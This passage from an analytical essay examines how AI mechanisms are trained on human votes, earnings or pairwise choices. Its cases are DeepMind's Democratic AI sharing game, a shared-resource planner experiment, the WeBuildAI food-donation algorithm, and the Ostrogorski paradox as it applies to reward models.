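
Koster and colleagues tested the AI-designed rule against the three baselines. They also tested it against human referees and a second AI-designed rule, which they had trained with simulated players who pursue their own earnings.

| Rival | Votes for the AI-designed rule | Published share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 60.8% |
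| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule trained with self-interested players | 421 of 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 players took part | 62.4% |

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent, though not in ways that change which rule won. The preprint breaks down the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule by endowment, and the groups add up to 1,768 votes, not 1,744. That would make the share 53.8 per cent. The larger figure is probably right, because it brings the number of participants in the first three experiments to the 4,776 that Koster and colleagues report. They also report 2,508 participants in the three baseline comparisons, but this covers only the libertarian and liberal egalitarian ones. Including the strict egalitarian comparison brings the total to 3,284.

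The comparison with self-interested players tested whether human data was needed. After every round, these simulated players adjusted their contributions in whichever direction would raise their own earnings, but they voted by the same formula as the virtual players. When endowments were unequal, training with them produced a rule that paid mainly the tail players. Real head players soon stopped contributing under this rule, and the group had less to share. In the moderately unequal games, where tail players had 6 or 8 coins, about two-thirds of people preferred the rule trained on imitations of human play. The margin was much smaller when tail players had 2 or 4 coins, and the two rules were practically tied when endowments were equal.

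For the last comparison, the researchers recruited 61 people who had played the game before, trained them as referees for up to an hour, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. All the groups had endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. The AI-designed rule won 62.4 per cent of the vote in the published paper; the preprint figure was 63.3 per cent. Human referees reacted less than the rule did to what people contributed. They were more reluctant to give the head player a low payout and gave tail players too little credit for putting in most of what they had.

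The human referees had practised on only three full games, while the network had trained on millions. Koster and colleagues reply that the humans had a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair sharing. The researchers also delayed the network's decisions so that players would not prefer it for its speed. Players did not know which referee was human, and the researchers accept that some might have preferred a person if they had known.

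### A near tie with the strongest rival

The victory over the liberal egalitarian rule matters most, because the other baselines were easier to beat. It also looks weaker on closer inspection. The preprint reports the votes separately for each set of endowments, along with the shares that the virtual players gave the AI-designed rule:

| Endowments | Virtual players' votes for the AI-designed rule | Real players' votes for it |
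| --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

Under the greatest inequality, most people voted for the liberal egalitarian rule. Koster and colleagues pool this group with the next most unequal one, which gives the AI-designed rule 47.4 per cent of the vote. They conclude that the two rules were equally good in these games, but pooling hides the fact that the AI-designed rule lost by 13 percentage points in the most unequal ones. Some of that margin may be due to chance, especially because four people who have played together tend to vote alike.

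The AI-designed rule's overall lead depends heavily on the games in which everyone started with the same amount of money. Without them, the rule received 711 of 1,396 votes, or 50.9 per cent. That is close to a draw in a study of how to share wealth between people who start with different amounts. The researchers' claim that their rule was more popular than the libertarian and strict egalitarian rules is much better supported, since it beat both at every level of inequality.

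The virtual players were also a poor guide to the vote shares. The simulation predicted a narrow win over the liberal egalitarian rule every time, with 51 to 52 per cent of the vote, but the real shares ranged from 43.5 to 64.5 per cent. Across all three baselines and all five sets of endowments, it predicted the winner correctly in 14 cases out of 15, so it was useful for choosing a direction but would have been a bad substitute for the final vote.

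One likely reason is that people responded to things the vote formula omits. Koster and colleagues analysed the real votes and found that only payout relative to endowment helped to predict them against every rival rule. Against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, the number of coins a player received also mattered, whatever her endowment. People also voted for the AI-designed rule over those two more often than any of the payout and contribution figures could explain.

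### What the votes expressed

After voting, players answered seven questions about the two referees, such as which was fairer, which would do more for cooperation and which would make everyone better off. Players' answers about which referee would make them individually better off best predicted their votes. Their views on fairness and the group's welfare also predicted their votes, but much less strongly. Koster and colleagues conclude that voting was mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested. Because the questions came after the vote, some players may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

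This affects what an AI can learn from such votes, because in this game a vote on a whole policy mainly showed which policy had paid the voter better, rather than which one she thought was right. Every voter knew whether she was the head player or a tail player and that she would keep that role. An annotator who compares two answers to a stranger's question has no such personal stake.

Votes are still useful when people vote out of self-interest. People can usually tell when a rule treats them badly, and adding up their votes shows how many it treats well. But if a rule wins by satisfying each voter's own interest, that doesn't show the rule is fair. A vote total also doesn't measure how well the group does. In a later experiment with a shared resource, members of the same team trained a mechanism to sustain contributions rather than to win votes.

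Players' experience is also limited evidence, because ten rounds were enough for them to feel the effects of a rule but perhaps not to understand it. Koster and colleagues note that people often choose differently when somebody describes their options than when they learn about them by trial and error. The researchers found it odd that players rated the AI-designed rule as more transparent and predictable than an equal split, even though an equal split is a very simple rule.

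### Who chose the alternatives

Koster and colleagues argue that their method spares researchers from deciding what an AI should aim for, because voters decide instead. But the researchers still made many of the decisions that shaped the outcome. They wrote the game and the vote formula, and they chose the rival policies and how many players would be rich. Every vote was between two options, and voters could not propose a third or say that they disliked both.

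In the preprint, Koster and colleagues present this as a safeguard. They write that people keep control partly by deciding which policies may compete, and that human policymakers should judge whether any rule is safe and fair before using it. They explicitly reject government by AI. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means that winning the vote shows only that people preferred a rule to the alternatives somebody had selected.

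A follow-up study, *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), removed the hand-picked opponent from training. It started with a random sharing rule and had groups play two games under it, without telling them that the rule was the same in both. The players then voted for the game they had liked more. The games differed only in how people happened to play, but that was enough for a network to learn which kinds of game people preferred. The original study had used a formula to model votes. The researchers then trained a new rule to win more votes from virtual players, tested it on new people, and repeated the cycle seven times, with 1,656 participants in all.

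The new rule was again close to the liberal egalitarian rule, and it treated head players harshly if they contributed too little. The two training procedures produced very similar rules, which suggests that the shape of the original rule did not depend on its opponent. In the final test, the new rule won 54.3 per cent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, narrowly missing the usual standard of statistical significance.

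Balaguer and colleagues criticise the original study for assuming that people behave the same way under every rule. This criticism may be too strong, because Koster and colleagues had described repeating their cycle with new data. The problem is real, though. In the follow-up study, networks that predicted players' behaviour well in one cycle predicted it less well in later cycles, after the rule had changed. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a general paradox: designers need good models of people to find a successful mechanism, but to build those models they need people who have already played under it. They add that participants who know their behaviour will train a system may act strategically to influence it, and the lottery does not protect against this.

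### Majority tyranny

The best-known objection to voting is that a majority can exploit the minority. Koster and colleagues concede that their method has this weakness. Their first reply is that it matters less in this game, because they modelled the endowments on real societies, where the disadvantaged outnumber the rich. In a summary for DeepMind's website, they repeat that the minority in their study were the better-off players.

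This reply depends on how many rich and poor players the researchers chose to put in the game. With three rich players and one poor one, the same training would favor a rule that pleased the rich. Some people would probably also disagree that outvoting someone matters less when that person has more money.

The vote formula offers a minority little protection. If a rule pays the head player 30 coins less than a rival rule over ten rounds, her chance of voting for it is about 1.5 per cent. If it pays her 60 coins less, her chance is almost zero, so taking the second 30 coins reduces the rule's expected votes by only about 0.015. Once a voter is nearly certain to vote against a rule, training barely penalizes the rule for taking more from her.

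In practice, the head player's ability to stop contributing protected her. The rule trained with self-interested players favoured the majority, but it did badly because the richest player withdrew her money and left everyone with a smaller fund. Minorities often lack this power. For example, people who depend on a public service can't discipline the majority by refusing to pay into it.

Second, Koster and colleagues reply that developers could change the training objective. They might add a penalty for unfair outcomes or set limits that protect particular groups, much as laws protect minorities from elected governments. In the preprint, they admit that there is no straightforward solution, and they do not endorse any particular safeguard. Someone would still have to decide which groups to protect and how many votes to give up for their sake, and the votes cannot settle either question.

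By 2025, Tacchetti and colleagues were calling training on votes "only a limited version of democracy", because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They suggested choosing participants more carefully and using more sophisticated voting rules, and hoped language models might help people reach agreement through discussion. In the original game, players could see one another's contributions but could not discuss what a fair share would be.

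## The 2025 shared-resource experiment: earnings against stated preference

Several of the Democratic AI researchers later trained a mechanism without using votes. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), they trained a neural network to maximise players' total earnings. Groups earned more under the network than under a simple rule the researchers had written, but players rated the simple rule higher.

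### A pool that shrinks and regrows

Four players share a pool of 200 units. In each round, an allocation mechanism, which the researchers call the social planner, offers each player part of the pool. Each player keeps some as earnings and returns the rest. Returned units grow by 40 per cent before they go back into the pool, which can't hold more than 200. If the pool falls to zero, it can't recover. Players didn't know that the game would last 40 rounds, and their bonuses depended on their earnings up to a randomly chosen round, so they had little reason to plan for the end.

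The pool stays full indefinitely if each player keeps just under 29 per cent of her offer. With offers of 50 units, each player keeps 14.3 and returns 35.7, and the 142.9 units returned grow to 200. The group then earns about 57 units a round, or nearly 2,300 over 40 rounds. If everyone keeps everything in the first round, the group earns 200 and the game ends. But if one player keeps more than the sustainable share while the others don't, she earns more than they do, at least for a while.

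### Equal, proportional and mixed shares

The researchers compared the AI planner with three baselines from a single formula:

offer to a player = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (her last return / everyone's last returns)

R is the current size of the pool. A w of 1 gives equal shares, a w of 0 gives shares in proportion to what each player returned in the last round, and a w of 0.5 gives a mixture. All three values begin with equal offers.

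The study's preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), reproduces the results screen from one opening round. Each player had received 50 units, and they returned 14, 0, 0 and 28. Those 42 units grew to 58.8, so the pool lost more than two-thirds of its value in one round. The formula gives these offers for the next round:

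| Player | Returned | Equal | Mixed | Proportional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14 | 14.7 | 17.15 | 19.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 14.7 | 7.35 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 14.7 | 7.35 | 0 |
| 4 | 28 | 14.7 | 26.95 | 39.2 |

For player 1, the mixed offer is half of 14.7 plus half of 19.6.

As long as the pool is below its limit, proportional sharing gives each player exactly 1.4 times what she returned. A returned unit increases her own next offer by only 0.35 under equal sharing and 0.875 under the mixed rule, so only proportional sharing gives a player back more than she returns. But Players 2 and 3 now have nothing, so under proportional sharing they can't return anything and will never receive another offer. The researchers call this a poverty trap. A single remaining player can keep the pool full on her own and collect all 57 units a round, so the total can be high even when inequality is extreme.

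### Higher earnings with four players

In Experiment 1, 160 groups played without any explanation of the mechanism, 40 under each baseline and 40 under the AI planner. The researchers had again trained the planner on virtual players, but this time they gave it a memory of earlier rounds.

The table shows how many games lasted all 40 rounds and the Gini coefficient of earnings, which measures inequality. With four players, the coefficient ranges from 0, when everyone earns the same, to 0.75, when one player earns everything.

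| Mechanism | Games that lasted | Games that lasted with all four players | Gini coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | none | just under 0.4 |
| AI planner | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

Koster and colleagues report that earnings under the planner were about 150 per cent higher than under proportional sharing, the best of the baselines. Inequality was low under the equal and mixed rules, but most of those groups exhausted the pool early and nobody earned much.

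The planner was less successful at keeping games going. About a third of its games still collapsed, and it didn't sustain the pool significantly longer than proportional sharing or keep significantly more players active than the mixed rule. Its main advantage was combining high earnings with moderate inequality. Among games that lasted to the end, those with higher total earnings tended to be more equal under the planner but less equal under proportional sharing.

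The planner had learned to adjust its offers to the size of the pool. When the pool was low, it favoured players who returned a lot, and when the pool was full, it shared more equally. To check this, the researchers gave it false information about the pool's size in games with virtual players. When they understated the size by 90 per cent, its offers became about as unequal as those under proportional sharing.

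It also excluded players often but briefly. It typically withheld offers for one to five rounds and then made a more generous one, which gave the player something to return. Under proportional sharing, a player who returned nothing even once was excluded permanently.

### A rule that fits on one line

A neural network's policy is hard to explain to the people it affects. The researchers therefore tried to capture the planner's main habit in the formula they already had, by letting w depend on the pool:

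w = (R/200)^k

They tried about a hundred values of k with virtual players, and k = 22 produced the highest earnings. With so large an exponent, sharing stays almost entirely proportional until the pool is nearly full:

| Pool | w | Offer to a player who returned nothing last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 195 | 0.57 | 28 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

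After the round in which players returned 14, 0, 0 and 28, this rule would give the two free riders almost nothing. Players 1 and 4 would have to rebuild the pool, and once they had nearly filled it, the free riders would receive enough to take part again. With an exponent of 1, a free rider would get about 4 units immediately. The simulations suggested that such small offers don't bring people back properly, and they drain the pool while it is low.

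In Experiment 2, with 40 groups per mechanism, earnings under the simple rule did not differ significantly from those under the AI planner and were higher than those under proportional sharing. The simple rule also produced less inequality than either. The virtual players had predicted these results well, although their training data included no games under the simple rule.

### The planner wins on earnings and loses on ratings

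The researchers then used the 990 games they had collected to train new virtual players and a new planner. In Experiment 3, 80 groups played under this planner and 80 under the simple rule. The planner led to higher total earnings but also more inequality than the simple rule.

The difference in earnings was modest. The published test statistics imply that a randomly chosen group under the planner would earn more than one under the simple rule about 61 per cent of the time. The difference in inequality was larger, with the simple rule producing the more equal result about 76 per cent of the time.

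Afterwards, players rated their agreement with eight statements on a five-point scale. They rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging people to contribute, and they were keener to play with its manager again.

Each player experienced only one of the two mechanisms and rated that one, so the ratings were not a vote between the two. Players also didn't know whether groups under the other mechanism were earning more or less than theirs. Players under the mechanism with higher total earnings were less satisfied with how it had treated them, but this doesn't show that anyone knowingly gave up money for fairness or clarity.

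It also doesn't show that the typical player earned less under the simple rule. In a hypothetical example, the four members of one group earn 400, 170, 170 and 170 units, and the members of another earn 200 each. The first group has the higher total, 910 against 800, but three of its four members earn less than anyone in the second. Its Gini coefficient is 0.19, slightly below the planner's average in Experiment 1. Self-interested players could therefore prefer a mechanism with lower total earnings.

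### What players were told

The two groups also received different explanations. Koster and colleagues told players under the simple rule that the manager would tend to give some flowers to everyone when there were many in the field (the game's name for the pool), and would favour those who had returned the most when there were few. They deliberately gave players under the AI planner a less informative message, saying only that it aimed to let all players make as much money as possible.

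This difference largely undermines the rating for clarity, because one group had read a description of the policy and the other hadn't. It could also have affected the ratings for fairness. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier experiments, describes research in which explanations made decisions seem fairer when they helped people see that the benefits were equal, and less fair when they drew attention to an uneven distribution. In the explanation of the simple rule, players read that at times everyone would receive a share, regardless of past conduct. The planner's explanation may have raised expectations that the planner then failed to meet. The planner had learned to maximise the group's total earnings, not each player's, and a player who received nothing for several rounds had good reason to doubt the explanation.

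In Experiment 2, players received full explanations of both proportional sharing and the simple rule. This makes comparing those two fairer, but it doesn't show how people would have rated the planner with a better description. To separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the method itself, the researchers could have told some groups under the simple rule only its goal, and told some groups under the planner that it withholds offers for a few rounds and then makes a generous one.

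Explanations may account for only part of the gap. Earnings were more equal under the simple rule. The preprint's supplement also shows that the planners sometimes excluded players who had just returned a sizeable sum. The simple rule can't do this, because it always offers a mixture of an equal share and a share proportional to what the player returned. Players saw everybody's offers and returns after each round, so they could have noticed this without any explanation. In *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025), another experiment on sharing, people's judgements of fairness depended on what they knew about other participants and on how the researchers framed the question.

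If people value being able to understand a rule, the simple rule's explainability is a real advantage as well as a flaw in the comparison. The researchers could describe that rule in a few sentences because it is simple, but they had no equally exact account of the network. A government or company that used such a network would have the same difficulty.

Other research suggests that people do value interpretability, within limits. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. Participants considered interpretability more important when the stakes were high and resources were scarce, but they put accuracy first. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two British citizens' juries that each spent five days comparing AI systems.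 The jurors preferred accuracy in healthcare, but in other settings they valued explainability at least as much. Unlike the players in Experiment 3, the jurors knew what they would be giving up.

### Earnings, votes or ratings as the target

Total earnings are a convenient training target because a computer can calculate them for millions of simulated games without asking anyone's opinion. In this experiment, they were also a good guide to whether a group would sustain its shared resource. But the total doesn't show how earnings were divided or whether people felt that the planner had treated them arbitrarily. In simulations, the researchers added a penalty for inequality to the planner's training. Increasing the weight of this penalty reduced both inequality and earnings, so a developer would still have to choose how to balance the two.

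Votes capture anything voters care about, including things the designer didn't think to measure. The Democratic AI votes were mostly self-interested, but players received no explanations, so unequal explanations couldn't bias the votes. A vote between the AI planner and the simple rule, by people who had played under both, would have been more informative than the ratings, although the researchers would still have had to decide what to tell voters about each.

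Separate ratings of fairness, clarity and satisfaction can help show why people dislike a mechanism. But they are a risky training target, because a developer could raise them by improving the description without changing the policy. Ratings may also change with experience. In Experiment 4, groups played three games in a row, and earnings rose from the first game to the third under the new planner but fell under proportional sharing. The researchers didn't include the simple rule in that experiment or repeat the questionnaire, so it is unknown whether players came to like the planner better as they got used to it.

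The most practical lesson for a developer choosing a mechanism may be to use more than one measure. The researchers used earnings to find a good policy, simplified it, and then asked people about the result. If they had looked only at earnings in Experiment 3, they would have chosen the planner and missed the inequality and the players' dissatisfaction.

### Beyond laboratory games

Koster and colleagues recruited only British and American participants and collected no demographic data, so they couldn't say whether the planner worked better for some groups than for others. The planner in their game also sets a quota for each player, whereas people can usually take what they like from a real fishing ground or forest. They suggest that safer early applications might include auctions, queues at amusement parks and incentives for contributing to online communities.

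Tacchetti and colleagues describe the field as "largely at a proof-of-concept stage". RegretNet, one of the networks they review that design auctions, finds the best possible design in cases where economists have already proved what it is, and raises more revenue than earlier methods in some cases where they haven't. For taxes and public health, the evidence comes mainly from simulated economies. A planner called the AI Economist set tax rates for simulated workers who gathered materials and built houses. It chose rates above 50 per cent at every income level, and up to 80 per cent for people on lower incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that voters would accept these rates. They say that mechanisms like these are not ready for real-world use, especially for redistributing wealth or setting health policy. They also argue that transparency helps make social policies legitimate, and that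 nobody has yet found a way to make powerful neural networks easy to interpret.

In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) extended the shared-resource game to larger populations, using simulated players instead of humans. Each individual in their networks belonged to several overlapping pools. Equal sharing led to almost no cooperation, while proportional sharing sustained cooperation at about half the maximum, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. Their trained planner brought cooperation close to the maximum, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. They too reduced the planner's policy to simpler rules, including one based on the state of the pool and another based on how many connections an individual has. The rule based on connections performed almost as well as the planner, but simulated individuals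 can't report whether they find a rule fair or would choose to live under it again.

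## A food donation service: choices between cases and approval of the whole policy

The players in the sharing games judged rules that researchers had designed, but at a food charity in Pittsburgh, people who gave, carried and received donated food helped build the rule. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked each person to compare possible recipients two at a time, built a model of that person's views from the choices, and used the models to cast votes on where each donation should go. The participants then looked at the models and recommendations, so the same people judged both single cases and a policy.

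The charity, 412 Food Rescue, matches surplus food from shops and caterers with organisations such as food pantries and shelters, and volunteers drive it there. Staff dispatchers chose a recipient for every donation, and on a busy day one dispatcher handled more than 100. They often chose whatever was convenient, and 20 per cent of the recipient organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would reduce the dispatchers' workload and spread the food more fairly. But sending food to needier places could mean longer drives for volunteers, and the staff weren't sure how to balance need against distance.

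### A separate model of each person

Lee and colleagues recruited three members of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors, counting a couple who took part together as one volunteer. They worked with the participants over a year and paid them $10 an hour. All but one were white. The people who eat the food did not take part. The researchers relied on staff at the recipient organisations to speak for them, partly because the charity had no contact details for the people receiving the food.

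In the first session, a website generated random pairs of imaginary recipients, and participants chose which one in each pair should get a donation. They each compared 40 to 50 pairs in an hour, thinking aloud. The questions covered eight factors: travel time, the size of the organisation, its area's access to fresh food, income and poverty rate, the time since its last donation, its total donations over three months, and whether the food on offer was a common type such as bread.

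The researchers then calculated how much weight each participant gave to each factor. A recipient's score is the weighted sum of its factors. To get from scores to choices they used the Thurstone-Mosteller model, a relative of the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that a person's impression of each option varies around its score in a bell curve, and that she picks whichever option impresses her more at that moment. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, the formula is:

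P(A over B) = Φ((score of A − score of B) / √2)

Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Here is a hypothetical case with three of the factors, each also expressed as a fraction of its maximum:

| | Travel time | Poverty rate | Last donation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near pantry | 12 minutes (0.2) | 12% (0.2) | 3 weeks ago (0.25) |
| Far pantry | 30 minutes (0.5) | 36% (0.6) | 9 weeks ago (0.75) |

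Suppose a volunteer's weights are −2 for travel time, 1.5 for poverty and 1 for the wait since the last donation. The near pantry scores 0.15 and the far one 0.65, so the model predicts that she will choose the far pantry 64 per cent of the time. For a dispatcher whose weight for travel time is −4 and whose other weights are the same, the near pantry scores slightly higher, at −0.25 against −0.35 for the far one.

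Lee and colleagues kept each person's weights separate, so the disagreement between this volunteer and this dispatcher would survive until the vote.

The researchers also tried neural networks and decision trees, but with so few answers per person, the simple weighted sum predicted best. Several participants favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones, which a single weight on size can't express. A version with curves could, but its predictions were slightly worse overall.

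### Choosing between two models of oneself

In a second session, 15 participants wrote a rule by hand, giving points to each factor and trying the result on a few pairs. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update their learned models.

Each of the 15 participants then answered 50 new comparisons as a test. The researchers drew the learned model and the handwritten one as graphs, without revealing which was which, and went through every test case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten people then decided that the learned model represented them better, and five chose their own rule.

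Lee and colleagues report test results for 14 of them. On average, the learned models predicted 83 per cent of a person's answers and the handwritten rules 78 per cent. The learned model did better for ten people and worse for three, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because many participants had updated the learned model more recently. Its accuracy ranged from 94 per cent for one food pantry worker to 56 per cent for one volunteer, little better than chance. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), by some of the same researchers, had mentioned a higher accuracy of roughly 90 per cent for food-rescue participants, many of whom had answered as many as 100 comparisons.

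Some people chose between their handwritten rule and the learned model for reasons other than accuracy. The director of a shelter chose his handwritten rule, although it predicted 76 per cent of his answers and the learned model predicted 90 per cent. He thought that policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. A member of the charity's staff had written a rule that favoured poor areas, but when she compared pairs she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She kept the learned model because she decided that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

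These two people each gave different answers about cases and about policy. Lee and colleagues suggest that writing rules may encourage idealistic views and that comparing pairs may bring out realistic ones. Their procedure let participants see the conflict and decide what to do about it, whereas an annotator who ranks chatbot answers usually never sees the reward model that developers fit to her choices.

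### The vote and the weights

For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. Lee and colleagues chose this voting rule because they wanted a simple one that still works well when the rankings are imperfect estimates of what people want, and they explained it to participants. Reward models can follow the same rule without any developer having chosen it.

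All but one of the participants who discussed the question thought some groups should have more say than others. Averaging their suggestions gave the charity's staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. The researchers divided each group's votes equally among its members. There were three staff members and eight people from recipient organisations, so each staff member had about 15 votes out of 100 and each person from a recipient organisation had three.

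Participants justified giving the staff the most influence by citing their knowledge of the whole operation, but the algorithm was also supposed to correct the staff's habits. In the staff's models, travel time and the last donation had much more weight than any other factor. The other groups weighted all the factors more evenly, except for the organisation's size.

Recipient organisations had an interest in the outcome, since they were helping to decide who would get free food. Lee and colleagues argue that nobody could gain by giving false answers, because each model takes part in many unpredictable decisions. This argument is convincing for a single donation but less so over time. The director of a small pantry knows that it will still be small next month, so a model that favours small organisations would help it in every vote. With three votes in 100 the effect would be limited, and the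 researchers say the question needs testing in practice.

The algorithm shows a dispatcher the 12 highest-ranked organisations, with each one's Borda score and its average ranking by each group, and the dispatcher makes the final choice. Almost all participants liked having a person in charge. One staff member pointed out that a computer would never know that someone at a certain organisation loves peaches and bakes pies with them.

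### Effects on a past season's donations

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity had handled between March and August 2018. They used all 23 learned or handwritten models, including those of eight people who had left after the early sessions.

| Measure | Dispatchers' choices | Algorithm's first choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gini index of donations (0 is equal, 100 is most unequal) | 68 | 42 |
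| Share going to the half of recipients with the fewest donations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The food would have gone to more organisations and poorer areas without longer drives. This is surprising, given the trade-off that worried the charity. One reason is that the dispatchers weren't already doing as well as possible. They hadn't planned the uneven distribution, which arose partly because they tended to remember recipients they had used recently. An algorithm that considers every recipient has an advantage over a busy person's memory, whatever its weights. The only other comparison was with choosing recipients at random, which lowered the Gini index to 32. Without a test against a simple rule written by one sensible person, it is hard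 to know how much of the improvement came from participation.

The simulation also left out some difficulties that dispatchers face. The researchers excluded recipients that were closed or didn't take the type of food on offer, but nobody in the simulation turned a donation down.

### What participants thought of the result

In a final session, participants saw graphs of their own model and of each group's average, tried out the recommendations and discussed them. All the participants said that including several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy to them. Eight became more sympathetic to the charity, some because they had learned how hard the decisions were. A manager at a recipient organisation thought the algorithm would be fair only "if you took the average of everybody".

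One volunteer called the algorithm fair because everyone had contributed, but she trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. She also couldn't tell whether other people had put as much effort into their models as she had. Seven participants wanted to see each group's first choice, because the top 12 often included none of these choices. This can happen with the Borda count because an organisation that everyone ranks fairly high may collect more points than one that a single group ranks first.

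The charity's staff also learned that some volunteers' models gave recipients' needs as much weight as travel time. The staff had assumed that volunteers wanted short drives above all. One staff member suspected that she had been hearing mainly from people who complained.

This is good evidence that people can take part in such a process and find it worthwhile, but weaker evidence that they approved of the policy. The participants had volunteered and given hours of their time, and they were talking to the researchers who had built the system. One donor said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust those researchers. Participants neither voted on whether to adopt the policy nor chose between it and another one.

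Other researchers have since built on the project. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) uses the project's models of 18 participants as test data for methods that infer how a decision-maker weighs different people's welfare. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a similar Borda vote for AI systems made of parts that different people contribute, but does not test one in its experiments.

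### When majorities on the parts reject the whole

The shelter director's answers about cases conflicted with his own rule. A group can have a similar conflict even if every member is perfectly consistent. Suppose five people use a chatbot for questions about health, money and travel, and its developer can train it to answer in style p, which is brief, or style q, which is detailed:

| Person | Health | Money | Travel | Prefers overall |
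| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | p | q | q | q |
| Ben | q | p | q | q |
| Carla | q | q | p | q |
| Dina | p | p | p | p |
| Emil | p | p | p | p |

If the developer asks about each type of question separately, p wins each vote by three to two. A reward model that learned these majorities correctly would score p higher on all three types. But if the developer asks people to choose between a chatbot that always uses p and one that always uses q, q wins by three to two. Ana, Ben and Carla each choose q because they prefer it on two of the three types.

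This is the Ostrogorski paradox. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt described it in 1976 and named it after Moisei Ostrogorski, who had argued that elections go wrong when they mix many issues. Kelly (1989), in *The Ostrogorski Paradox*, presents the same pattern with two candidates and three political issues, where the winner holds the minority position on every issue. Pigozzi (2005), in *Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making*, calls the outcome unstable because it depends on the level at which the group combines its views.

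The example does not show that the vote on whole policies is the right one. Style p matches nine of the 15 preferences in the table and q matches six, so p is the better policy if every match counts equally. Style p also gives each person at least one type of answer in the style she likes, whereas q gives Dina and Emil none. But three of the five people get what they want more often under q. The table doesn't show how much each person cares about each type of question, and the votes on whole policies assume that everyone weighs the types equally. If Ana cared more about health than about money and travel together, she would vote for p, and p would win both the vote on whole policies and the comparisons of single answers.

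The developer could also mix the styles. Two styles and three types of question give eight policies, and Kelly proves that whenever the paradox occurs with three issues, none of the eight beats all the others. Here, q throughout beats p throughout. A policy that uses p for travel and q for everything else beats q throughout by three votes to two, since the two policies differ only on travel. But p throughout beats that mixed policy by two votes to one, with Ana and Ben indifferent. These three policies form a Condorcet cycle, so the result again depends on the order of voting.

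*Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) studies a compromise in which the developer considers only policies that more people support than oppose, and picks the one closest to the separate majorities' choices. Here, using q for health and p for money and travel would qualify. Four of the five people get their preferred style on at least two types, so they support it, while Ana gets hers on none. The policy would still lose a direct vote against using p throughout, because a majority prefers p for health.

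The paradox is rare if preferences are random. In Kelly's simulations with three issues, it occurred in 1.5 per cent of cases with five voters and 3.6 per cent with 21, and it became rarer as the number of issues grew. *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox*, which allows for voters who tend to follow a party line, puts the probability of its strict form below 2 per cent for large electorates. Real preferences aren't random, so we can't infer much from these figures about how often chatbot users would produce the paradox.

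The paradox can't arise if majorities are large enough, as *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* notes. If they average at least 75 per cent, following them overrules at most a quarter of all individual preferences. For most people to prefer the opposite policy, more than half of them would have to be overruled on more than half of the issues, which is more than a quarter of all preferences. A group that split 84 to 16 on every pair would avoid the paradox, and its members would agree about as often as InstructGPT's contractors did. But a wider public may be more divided than contractors OpenAI had screened.

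### Properties that no single pair contains

In the example of the five users, the separate votes determine the vote on the whole policy, but often they don't, because people also care about how a policy's answers relate to one another.

Variety is the simplest case. Suppose many users ask a chatbot to name their new bakery, and annotators prefer one suggestion to every alternative. Training on these comparisons can lead the model to give that name nearly every time, as in the hypothetical career advice in the section on InstructGPT. Hundreds of bakeries would then have the same name, but an annotator who sees only two suggestions for one bakery can't object to the repetition.

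Lee and colleagues partly solved this problem by including the date of each recipient's last donation and its recent total of donations among the factors. A participant who wanted to spread the food around could favour the organisation that had waited longer. So a developer can sometimes bring a property of the whole policy into a single comparison by describing the history, but has to anticipate which history will matter. Participants could not have learned from comparing two recipients that a fifth of the organisations were getting 70 per cent of the food.

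Even-handedness across topics is harder to include. If a chatbot writes a rousing speech for one party's candidate and a dull one for the other party's, an annotator who compares two drafts of the dull speech may pick the better draft without noticing the bias. To notice it, she would have to see the speeches for both candidates and judge whether they are equally good, rather than choose the better one.

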